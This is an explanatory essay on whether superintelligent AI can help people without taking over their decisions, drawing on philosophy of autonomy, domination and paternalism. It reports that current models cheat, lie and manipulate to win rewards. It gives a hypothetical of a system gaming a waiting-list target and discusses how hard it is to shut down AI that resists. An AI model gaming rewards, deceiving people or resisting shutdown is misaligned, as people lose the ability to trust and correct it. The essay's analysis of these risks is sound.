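# Can superintelligent AI preserve human autonomy and flourishing instead of replacing human decisions?

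## What the question asks

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work, from research and engineering to law, planning and persuasion. Developers write about it as something not yet built, and their definitions differ somewhat. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, write of billions of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. The debate over human control is about superintelligence in this sense, but the US government has lately used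 the word more loosely. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

Superintelligent AI might cure diseases, end much poverty and give people far more freedom to live as they like. The worry is that it might also take over the decisions that shape their lives, because it would make many of those decisions better than they do. The question is whether people could have this help and still make the decisions about their own lives and the future they share.

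Developers now treat this as a practical matter because AI has begun to speed up its own development. In early November 2026 the AI company Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to disclose that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It added that future models might "imminently" bring the company to its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Later that month Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a rapid series of basic advances in training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. These claims about future progress are forecasts, and a count of code contributions is a poor measure of scientific progress. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to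 work on?* (2026), a keynote address to machine-learning researchers, also takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Objectives, rewards and alignment

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In Pachocki's simplified account, a developer first trains a model on a very large body of data to predict what comes next, then uses other techniques to draw out the abilities the model has learned. One of those techniques is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

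The score is called the reward. Training produces a policy, which is the system's overall rule for turning a situation into an action. This rule is spread across a vast set of numbers that no one can simply read. The objective is the result the designers want. People also use "objective" for the result that a trained system's behaviour actually pushes towards, which may not be what the designers want.

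A city that wants healthier residents might reward an AI system for shortening hospital waiting lists. The system could earn that reward by treating patients sooner or by making it harder to join the list. If the reward depends only on the length of the list, nothing in training favours the honest method. Christiano and Wiblin report that this kind of problem is already common. They say current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

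Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what its principal wants from it. The principal is the person or body whose instructions or interests the system serves. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) uses the common short definition, in which an aligned system acts in line with human intentions. Anyone who calls a system aligned has to specify whom it is aligned with and which of their wants it serves, and the short definition leaves both open. Instructions and interests can conflict, as when a patient tells the doctor to stop bringing up smoking. A council's intentions may also differ from those of the residents who elected it.

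Even a perfectly aligned AI system could leave people with nothing to decide. For example, a city council might have a system that does exactly what the council intends. In the first year, the council asks it to draft the health budget. The draft is better than any the finance office has produced, so the next year the council tells the system to go ahead and report back only if something goes wrong. The finance office shrinks because it has little to do. Hospitals start to plan around the system's forecasts, and new councillors arrive who have never watched anyone argue over a budget. After ten years, the system has followed every instruction and residents are healthier, but the council no longer makes any decisions about health.

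Being able to take the budget back may not be enough to keep the council in charge of it, even if an aligned system would return it on request. After ten years, the councillors may have only a general wish that things go well, with no views about the budget for the system to follow. The system would then be making the choices, even if it faithfully serves that wish. The councillors might also not notice a reason to ask for the budget back, or be able to do the work once they had it.

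OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, lists human control and alignment with human intent as separate requirements. On 30 November, OpenAI warned that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond people's control if it vastly exceeded their understanding.

If the city's story happened everywhere, it could end in what Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call permanent human disempowerment. Humanity would lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people survived and even prospered, and on their account it requires no hostile machine. People transfer important authority to AI, gradually lose their own capacity to act on events, and then lose the means of restoring it. The paper is a conceptual analysis and puts no probability on this outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki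 also insist that each transition needs its own evidence, so extensive delegation alone does not show that permanent disempowerment will follow.

### From advice to handover

How much people give up depends on the terms on which they use the system. Suppose that the city has €90 million to spend on health next year. The money would pay for a second emergency department or for a large programme of home visits to old people, but not for both. The council could bring AI into that choice in five ways:

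1. AI informs. The system forecasts what each option would do to deaths, waiting times and costs, and how uncertain the forecasts are. The councillors draw up the budget.
2. AI recommends. The system drafts a complete budget, with reasons, and favours the home visits. The councillors may amend the draft or throw it out, and no money moves until they vote.
3. AI decides subject to veto. The system issues the budget, which takes effect after thirty days unless the council blocks it.
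4. AI decides and people may later revoke. The system moves money from week to week as it sees fit. The council cannot stop a payment in advance, but it can vote to reverse the policy or to take the whole budget back.
5. AI decides for good. The system sets this budget and every later one, and the council has no means of changing that.

Letting the system decide subject to veto, rather than only recommend, reverses what happens when the council does nothing. If the council ignores a recommendation, there is no new budget, but if it ignores a veto period, the system's budget takes effect. If the council can only revoke a decision after it takes effect, it can correct only what is still reversible. For example, if the system closes a maternity ward in March and the midwives have found other jobs by June, a vote in September will not reopen it.

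Delegation means giving a task or decision to an AI while keeping a usable power to take it back. Handover means giving it away without that power. In theory, then, handover begins only when the AI's authority to decide becomes permanent.

In practice it can begin much sooner, because people may be unable to use a power they formally hold. If the budget has 40,000 lines, rests on reasoning that no councillor can follow and has no alternative, the council can use its thirty-day veto only by leaving the hospitals without money, so it will never use it. Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that people may keep when they delegate: effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For the city, these would be a binding vote, a finance office that can still write a budget, and hospitals and banks that follow the council's instructions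 when they conflict with the system's. The council could find out whether it still has them by preparing one year's budget without the system. This would be expensive, and more expensive the longer the council waited.

Conversely, if a charter grants an AI control of the budget for ever, a later council may still be able to repeal it, provided somebody can still do the work and the AI does not prevent the repeal. With superintelligence, that last condition cannot be taken for granted. Christiano argues in his lectures that shutting down AI systems that are trying to take over would be harder than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch may not be enough, partly because people may depend on the system and partly because it is difficult to detect that something is wrong.

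Some people would instead draw the line by subject. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026, during a public dispute among AI executives over handing decisions to AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear enough for cars, but a health budget fits both categories. It is a technical problem about beds and staff, and also an act of government because it determines whose illness takes priority.

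Another proposal divides the work between ends and means. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki as writing that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". On this plan, the council would choose the aims, with AI only informing it, and the system would then decide the allocations, subject to revocation. That mixture may be sensible, but an aim such as "prevent early deaths" doesn't specify how many hip replacements the city should give up to prevent one, and the system would have to decide that every week. If the councillors never see those decisions, they have delegated some of the ends as well as the means. The scale therefore applies to each decision separately, and a city can be at several points on it at once.

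### Whether anyone can build it, whether people would control it, and which people

Whether such AI will be "safe" or "under human control" is at least three questions, though people often discuss it as one. Three imaginary cities show how the answers can differ.

In the first city, the system shortens the waiting lists by striking patients off them. The council finds out, switches the system off and goes back to last year's budget. The builders have failed, but the council was in control throughout. In another city, the system does just what the council hoped for, but after some years nobody could run the hospitals without it, so the council has lost control even though the builders succeeded. In the last city, the system works as intended and promptly obeys human orders, but the orders come from two aides in the mayor's office, and the council reads about them in the newspaper. People control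 that system, but they may be the wrong people, and nobody chose them.

Informed people disagree sharply about whether anyone can build a superintelligence that reliably does what its principals want. Christiano and Wiblin maintain that none of the proposed fixes for cheating and deception is reliable yet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Neither position has been demonstrated, since superintelligent systems do not exist.

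Whether people would be in control depends on them and their institutions as much as on the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do, at time t, that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If the first quantity grows faster than the second, the gap widens. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, and the authors are careful about what would follow if someone could. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, while a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that news about AI's capabilities covers only half of the matter. On the other half Pachocki is not optimistic: he expects AI to help with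 alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the acceleration he thinks possible, which is part of the case for OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people.

The remaining question is which people should make the decisions. That is a political question, and better engineering would not answer it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance of power in which no single actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest. Critics ask why the companies should arrange that balance. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, given that Amodei's company was winning the race.

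The usual vocabulary makes this last question easy to miss. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future". But humanity as a whole has no governing body and does not vote, so any control over AI will belong first to particular companies, governments and users. Everyone else will have a share only if they can hold those in control accountable.

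## Autonomy, flourishing and freedom from domination

People who worry about AI taking over human decisions may fear different losses. Some fear that people will stop running their own lives, others that those lives will go worse, and others that everyone will live at the mercy of something stronger. Philosophers call the goods at stake autonomy, flourishing and freedom from domination. A person can often have one without the others. For example, a system that protects people's flourishing may still leave them dominated.

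### Autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form aims and act on them by their own informed, unmanipulated judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly defines it as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of "manipulative or distorting external forces".

A woman's doctor has found a slow-growing tumour, and she has to decide how to treat it. For the decision to be hers, she needs options, and if the hospital offers only surgery she has little to decide. She has to be competent to choose, which means she can understand the risks, imagine living with each result and stick to a plan. Her aims should be her own, so if she wants above all to keep singing in a choir, that should be because she cares about singing. Nobody should manipulate her, for instance by showing her only the most frightening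 statistics.

She could have some of these without the rest. A prisoner may have excellent judgement but almost no options, while a small child in a toyshop has many options but little judgement. The woman might also have absorbed her aims from her surroundings without noticing, in which case they might not be her own even though nobody set out to manipulate her.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply these ideas to people who use AI to help them decide, such as doctors, judges and drivers. They group the conditions for autonomy under competence and authenticity (having motives and values that are truly one's own), and argue that AI can damage both even when the user is free to ignore it. They focus on autonomy within particular fields, so on their account a doctor could lose it in diagnosis but keep it elsewhere.

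Buijsman and colleagues begin their argument about competence with ordinary tools. A skilled user mostly works through a tool without thinking about it, but notices when something goes wrong and then looks at it critically. For example, a radiologist who sees that a patient is not holding their breath pauses the scan. Most AI systems give no such sign that something is wrong. They become less reliable when a case differs from their training data, but the output looks the same, and a system may express high confidence in a wildly wrong answer. The user therefore can't tell when to trust it and when to check. Buijsman and colleagues count this as damage to the user's autonomy as well as to accuracy, because people who can't tell whether a decision serves their aims are not really using those aims to guide it.

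Over the years the skill may fade, or beginners may never acquire it. Users may also lose confidence in their own judgement, which makes them less willing to overrule the system when they should. Some of these losses are harmless. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who works with an AI may reasonably give up some ability to write code alone, if the two together write better code than the programmer used to. They are more worried about people losing the ability to make decisions and losing control over their own values.

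On authenticity, they accept that people's values change throughout their lives. Their minimum condition is that people can, at least in principle, become aware of a change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits the rest of what they care about. Some early evidence suggests that users pick up a system's slant without noticing, but the studies are short, and the claim that such shifts build up over years is still a conjecture. If it is right, the loss of authenticity would be worse than a loss of skill. People can sometimes recover a skill by doing without the system for a while, but a change in values is harder to notice and undo, partly because people judge it by the changed values.

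Their remedies mostly concern how people and machines share the work. Designers could add warnings for unusual cases and brief interruptions that prompt users to reflect. Employers could require regular practice without AI. Above all, people should have a task of their own instead of correcting the machine's work, as in a breast-screening study where a radiologist and an AI read the scans separately and either could refer a patient for more tests. Their follow-up, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, maintains that the role given to the AI remains crucial even when the system reports how uncertain it is. But these remedies assume that the person still has something to contribute. A radiologist reading scans alongside a superintelligence might add only mistakes, and the hospital would then be harming patients to preserve the radiologist's autonomy.

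AI could also increase autonomy. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions technology among the supports that can make autonomous living possible. The woman with the tumour might understand her options much better after an evening of putting questions to a well-informed AI than after ten minutes with a busy surgeon.

### Flourishing

Flourishing means that a life goes well for the person living it. Philosophers usually call this well-being. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. It follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in dividing theories of well-being into three families, based on pleasure, desire and a list of objective goods. Each family gives a different account of what people would lose by having a machine look after them.

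According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a well-known difficulty with this view. Offered either eighty years of rich human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, with very faint pleasures, for as long as they liked, many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length. But if Bentham is right, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. John Stuart Mill, another utilitarian, answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, though critics reply that this means valuing something besides pleasure. A follower of Bentham would not object to a machine that kept people comfortable forever, provided they didn't get bored.

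On the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. The thing they want must really happen, and a feeling of satisfaction is neither necessary nor enough. A machine can therefore give a man the tidy garden he wants, but it can't make the garden for him if he wants to have made it himself. One weakness of the theory is that a carer could also satisfy people's desires by teaching them to want very little. Partly to deal with mistaken or distorted desires, some versions count what a person would want under ideal conditions, such as full information. The definition of subjective theories in PhilPapers' *Well-Being* allows for this. A superintelligent helper could then claim to know better than the man himself what he would want if he knew everything.

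According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them. The psychologist Martin Seligman, for example, lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. An AI could give people more time with their friends, but it couldn't accomplish anything on their behalf. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, and an AI that follows it has a reason to press those things on people who don't want them.

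The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at what people are able to do and be. They call what a person actually does or is "functionings", and the real opportunities to achieve them "capabilities". Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but the one who fasts could eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including practical reason (being able to form a view of the good and plan one's life) and control over one's political and material surroundings. On this approach, a machine that fed, housed and entertained everyone would meet only some of people's needs, because they would also need to be able to live differently if they chose. Nussbaum offers her list as an account of what a just society owes its members. It doesn't settle how well any particular life goes, since someone with every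 capability may waste them all and be miserable.

### Domination and self-government

Domination is being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. The best-known modern account comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who draws on a republican tradition dating back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. They dominate you if they can do this more or less as they please. An employer who could sack workers for their political opinions may let them all speak freely at election time, but on Pettit's view the workers are still speaking by the employer's permission.

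In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit recalled the Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave is unfree even if the master never gives an unwelcome order. Pettit's more recent example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under the law and customs of the time. Torvald would still dominate her even if he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having the power. Changing the law would take the power from him.

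Pettit wants to protect the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He does not ask for protection against every nuisance. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that this makes domination inescapable. Your neighbours could always band together against you, so on this account they would seem to dominate you permanently. Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent that could interfere from the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist. That possibility should worry you only in proportion to its likelihood. You have a further complaint against an existing agent with power over you, however unlikely it is to use that power.

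Pettit's distinction applies well to superintelligence, although he is writing about people and organisations. No superintelligence has power over anyone today, and the prospect of one is a risk to weigh by its probability. If somebody built one and gave it unbreakable control of the world's hospitals and banks, its kindness would make harm less likely but wouldn't end the domination. It would probably count as an agent by Pettit's test, which is roughly whether a system can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of them. Training it to be benevolent would only give it good will like Torvald's. To meet Pettit's complaint, people would need a check on its power that doesn't depend on its good will, as the law can be on a husband's.

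A defender of such a system might reply that training could make it not only well-meaning but incapable of wanting to interfere. That would be hard to verify, and whoever trained the system might still be able to retrain it, in which case people would be under the trainers' power instead. Kolodny would focus on the trainers from the start, because he thinks that the real wrong is subordination, or having to live as another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can subordinate anyone. On this view, the people who run a machine could make others their inferiors, but the machine itself could not.

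Freedom from domination also depends on collective self-government, which is a group's control over the decisions it makes in common. This is separate from individual autonomy, which concerns a person's own life. In the city whose AI system sets the health budget, a resident may freely choose her doctor, diet and treatment even though no citizen can change the budget. In a city that governs itself, voters may still close a clinic that a resident depends on.

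Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for people on the losing side of a political decision. Citizens should share control of the government through elections and the right to contest its decisions in the courts, in the media and through protest. They should share it equally enough that someone who gets a prison built behind their house has good reason to think it was bad luck and not the work of a hostile will. An AI system could allocate the health budget more fairly than any council and still fail this test, because citizens would have no share in controlling it. Giving every resident a brilliant personal adviser wouldn't fix this if residents no longer had a vote for the advice to inform.

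### Four test cases

Invented cases can separate these notions by holding most things fixed.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, in which a person floats in a tank and seems to be living whatever life they like. Suppose a woman enters it with full understanding, and only she can control it and the timer that will wake her. She has made an autonomous choice and nobody dominates her. The remaining question is whether her life can lack something important to flourishing even if it feels perfect from the inside. If she seems to spend ten years writing novels and making friends, then on the pleasure theory, nothing is missing. On the desire theory, something probably is, because she wanted to write a novel, not just seem to write one. On most objective lists, real friendship is missing too. Many people say they would refuse the machine. This somewhat weakens the pleasure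 theory, but they may just be afraid that the machine would break down, or attached to the life they already have.

Suppose a man has an adviser that is always right by his own standards. He asks it which job to take, whom to marry and what to say at his father's funeral, and he always follows its advice. He has options, no one coerces him, and his life goes well. This case isolates competence, meaning the use of one's own judgement. Buijsman and colleagues' argument about missing warning signs doesn't apply, because the adviser never fails. If something is still wrong, either the man can't know that the adviser is always right, or judging for oneself matters even when it doesn't improve the result.

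The man might have thought hard about deferring to the adviser and decided to do so. Reath (1998) points out in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that autonomy allows people to take on binding obligations after critical reflection. The man's deference would then be his own choice, at least while he can still reconsider it. After twenty years without practice, he may not be able to. The adviser may also dominate him. Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, so an adviser that could lie at will to a client who believes everything and can check nothing has the power Pettit objects to, even if it always tells the truth. The case isolates the question of competence only if the adviser cannot lie.

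In the third case, a guardian has complete legal authority over an adult ward and meets her every need. She is contented, thinks for herself and has her own aims, and the guardian has never refused her anything. She lacks only security, because the guardian could end any of this tomorrow. Domination is therefore the only thing wrong with her situation. The case resembles that of the kindly master, without the associations of slavery. She would also lose some autonomy if the guardian had brought her up to want only what the guardian provides, and her contentment would then be weak evidence of her well-being. Sen similarly argued against measuring well-being by satisfaction, because people in deprivation often learn to want less.

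Finally, a retired teacher puts all his savings into a restaurant. Everyone who knows the trade tells him it will probably fail. He understands the odds, has wanted to do this for most of his life, and is under no pressure from anyone. The restaurant fails, and he is poor until he dies. He had autonomy and nobody dominated him, but on most theories of flourishing his choice made his life go worse, so the case separates autonomy from flourishing. A superintelligent helper might have been able to stop him. Whether it should have done so depends partly on how much his autonomy was worth.

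### Whether autonomy is part of flourishing

The argument that autonomy is part of flourishing compares two lives with the same health, income, friends and pleasures. In one, the person chose their own work and spouse, while in the other a hidden manager arranged everything. If the chosen life is better for the person who lives it, and nothing else differs, then choosing must itself be part of what makes a life go well. Mill similarly wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* notes that if making decisions for oneself is part of a person's good, then facts about health and income alone can't show whether interference left someone better off.

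The main objection is that people may be reacting to the deception or the danger in the comparison, rather than to the missing choice. The person in the arranged life has been deceived and would probably be horrified to find out, and hidden managers in real life tend to have bad intentions.

If autonomy is part of flourishing, a superintelligent helper would have to count every interference as a loss to the person. It could still interfere if the gain in health or happiness outweighed that loss. It could also restrict autonomy now for the sake of more autonomy later, which is one justification for keeping people from drugs that destroy the mind. A helper that tried to maximise a person's autonomy over a lifetime might therefore interfere a great deal in a young adult's choices.

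The opposing argument is that choosing is valuable only as a means to other goods. People usually know their own tastes and circumstances and care about how their lives turn out, so their choices tend to suit them. They also learn from choosing and often enjoy it. But nobody feels diminished because an engineer chose the thickness of their floorboards. On this view, nothing is lost by letting someone else decide if they would choose better and the person wouldn't mind.

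This is convincing about floorboards but much less so about marriage or religion. People who hold the view can answer that most of us want to make those choices ourselves, so we lose something when we can't. But the loss then depends on that desire, and a sufficiently capable helper could remove the desire instead of respecting it. A helper acting on this view could take over any decision it makes better than we do, and could treat our wish to decide as something to manage.

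One can also defend autonomy without making it part of flourishing. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes an argument from a right of autonomy, which interference violates whether or not its consequences are bad. Kantians often hold a strict version, which requires us to respect an adult's rational agency however mistaken the decision. A helper that accepted this version could warn the teacher as clearly as it liked, but would have to let him open his restaurant. A defender of the right has to accept that he would still end up poor.

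Of these positions, the view that choosing is only a means gives human decisions the weakest protection against superintelligence, because it protects them mainly while people make them well.

### Overruling people for their own good

Paternalism is interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely because you believe it will benefit them. Standard examples include laws requiring motorcycle helmets and a doctor hiding a diagnosis from a patient. Stopping people from harming others is not paternalism.

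In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may never compel competent adults for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that individuals know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else and care more about them, so when society interferes, it will probably do so wrongly. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against paternalism, since people sometimes misjudge their own interests. Mill's second argument is that being able to choose is good regardless of how wise the choice is, and that coercing adults for their own good denies their standing as independent people.

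Superintelligence would threaten the argument from results, because a system that had followed someone's choices for twenty years might predict what would make them happy better than they could. Better predictions would not affect the argument from people's standing, which does not depend on their being right.

Dworkin nevertheless thinks some paternalism is acceptable, because reasonable people would agree to it in advance. His model is Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower him. Since we all know we can be ignorant or weak-willed, it makes sense to take out what Dworkin calls "social insurance policies", which let the state interfere in limited ways. They might cover dangerous decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking addictive drugs. He suggests an enforced waiting period for decisions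 people make in great distress. He would also allow some interference where people know of a serious danger but don't really take it in, as with many smokers.

Because this consent could permit almost anything, Dworkin wants strict limits. The authorities must prove that the harm is serious and likely, and must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs more. He would require seat belts, which barely affect driving, but he would not ban mountaineering, which may be central to a climber's identity. The teacher's restaurant is more like mountaineering. Requiring the teacher to take a month to think it over might be reasonable, but banning the plan would not be.

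Other common distinctions give a helper less guidance than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism describes soft paternalists, who would interfere only to make sure that the teacher is acting voluntarily and knows the risks, and would then leave him alone. A weak paternalist would also correct his choice of means if it were likely to defeat his own ends, while a strong paternalist would overrule the ends themselves if they were mistaken. Most people have aims that conflict, and almost anything they do sets back one of them, so even weak paternalism would give a helper that could see every such conflict grounds to interfere several times a day.

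Dworkin's limits also reflect his distrust of legislators, to whom he attributes "ignorance, ill-will, and stupidity". A superintelligent helper would not be ignorant or stupid, but its intelligence would not be evidence of good will. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him up because of a danger he could name, and they would untie him once the ship had passed. His situation differs from that of people who agreed to let a superintelligence overrule them whenever it saw fit, with no end date and no way to cancel.

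A very capable helper should rarely need force, since it could usually find something less restrictive. It might explain the risks in terms the teacher would take in, or arrange for him to run someone else's restaurant for a month. It could also use what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, which change how choices are presented so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them by their own standards. Enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out is a standard example. Nudges forbid nothing, and plenty of people still opt out when an employer designs them. But a superintelligent helper might be able to work out exactly which wording would make the teacher give up his plan, and then the helper would have made the decision even though he kept all his options.

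## Whether better decisions are a reason to hand them over

A superintelligent helper that talked the teacher out of his restaurant would probably have been right that it would fail. On one view, being right is enough. If AI reliably decides better than people do, people should let it decide, in government as well as in private life. The argument has three premises:

1. AI will make better decisions than people, by people's own standards.
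2. Worse decisions cost lives and welfare.
3. Nothing people gain by keeping a decision outweighs that cost.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributes roughly this reasoning to Amodei and others. She writes that they think it irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Amodei says this misrepresents him.

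Even opponents of the AI industry can see the appeal of handing decisions to AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* imagines robot surgeons that are better than human ones in every respect. It might then be unethical to let people perform surgery unless there was no alternative. If AI surpassed people in every field, letting them run society could come to seem like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

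The premises are more plausible for some decisions than for others. Driving, medical triage and legislation give quite different results.

### Cars, hospital beds and laws

Defenders of the argument usually start with self-driving cars, which are a good case for them. Nearly everyone on the road wants to arrive soon without hurting anybody. Crashes are also frequent and easy to count, so a regulator can tell which kind of driver is safer. Suppose human drivers kill 30,000 people a year in some country, and self-driving cars would kill 6,000 over the same distance. Keeping human drivers would then mean 24,000 more deaths a year. Some people love driving and others earn their living by it, but few would say this outweighs so many deaths. According to Mills, proponents conclude that people should then drive far less, if at all.

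Cars also suit the argument because advice to a driver is no substitute for letting the machine act. A driver who waits for a recommendation to brake will often brake too late, so it hardly matters whether AI is compared with advised or unaided drivers. It matters more for decisions where advice is useful, because people can consult AI and still decide for themselves. They then lose only the difference between what AI would achieve alone and what they achieve with its advice, and a comparison with unaided people exaggerates that loss.

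However, people agree only up to a point about what counts as better driving. A lower top speed would save lives but make every journey longer. A car might protect its passenger slightly better by passing closer to cyclists. If the new cars killed far fewer motorists but a few more pedestrians, total deaths would fall but walking would become more dangerous. A government can't determine from crash statistics how to weigh these things. But it can settle the trade-offs in advance, by setting speed limits and safety rules, and leave the driving to the car. Because the government can also ban the cars again, it has delegated the driving rather than handed it over.

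Triage is deciding which patients to treat first when a hospital can't treat them all. Imagine a hospital with one free intensive-care bed, three patients who need it, and an AI system whose forecasts are as accurate as forecasts can be:

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Years of life left if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, 75 | 20% | 70% | 10 |
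| Beth, 30 | 60% | 90% | 50 |
| Carla, 50 | 5% | 25% | 30 |

The bed raises Ahmed's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, more than anyone else's, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives should give it to him. Multiplying each patient's gain in survival chance by the years they have left gives 5 years for Ahmed, 15 for Beth and 6 for Carla, so a hospital that wants to save the most years of life should choose Beth. A hospital that puts the patient in most danger first should choose Carla, who will almost certainly die without the bed.

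All three rules have serious defenders, and better forecasts wouldn't show which is right, because these forecasts are already as good as they can be. The system would still be useful, since a tired doctor who misjudges the chances may give the bed to the wrong patient by the hospital's own rule, and somebody may die as a result. So AI can decide better once the hospital has a rule, but "better" has no agreed meaning when the hospital is choosing the rule. Advice would also do more good here than on the road, since a doctor usually has a minute to read a recommendation. If the system only advised, the hospital would lose out only when doctors rejected good recommendations.

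If parliament decides to fix the rule by law and asks an AI system which rule the public favours, there may be no such rule. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups. The first prefers saving lives to saving years, and saving years to treating the most endangered first. The second ranks years first, danger second and lives last. The third ranks danger first, lives second and years last. Two thirds of voters then prefer lives to years, two thirds prefer years to danger, and two thirds prefer danger to lives, so whichever rule the system picks, two thirds would rather have one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. A points system would usually produce a winner, but different points systems can produce different winners, and somebody has to choose which system to use.

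Legislation has other features that weaken the case for letting AI decide. A fleet of cars makes millions of trips, but a country passes few laws of any one kind, may wait decades for their effects, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Even people who agreed on the aim would find it hard to establish that the AI's laws were better. People also change their minds while they argue about a bill, so the standards they end up with can't always be measured beforehand. And a parliament has months to study advice, so it could learn from AI what each version of a bill would do and where the loopholes are, and then vote.

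Legislators often ignore good advice, out of stubbornness or to please their donors, and most of the harm from leaving legislation to them would come from this. Defenders of handover can cite this problem, but it supports only delegation, which people can reverse. It is a reason for people to let AI make a decision only as long as AI makes it better than they would. To justify handover, one would also have to show that people's power to take the decision back does more harm than good.

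### The claim that handover will come anyway

Another argument is that people will hand over control whether or not they should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes and opposes this argument in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay based on a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. He says that the technology industry has many hopeful plans for machines but none for institutions, and that its most common expectation about institutions, whispered or left unsaid, is that human primacy will end.

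Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its capital. They do this better than human competitors, even those who use AI, so managers who only take advice from AI can no longer keep up. If the managers only slow the company down, they have a powerful incentive to hand over control. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of it without deciding to. Ball leaves open what would follow. Machines that cared about people might look after them very well, a few people might hold extraordinary power, or everyone might be equally powerless.

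The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told his audience that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will inevitably sideline humans, not a belief that this is good. Inevitability wouldn't make it right to hand over decisions. But if people were certain to lose control, they should probably work on making the machines benevolent instead of trying to keep control.

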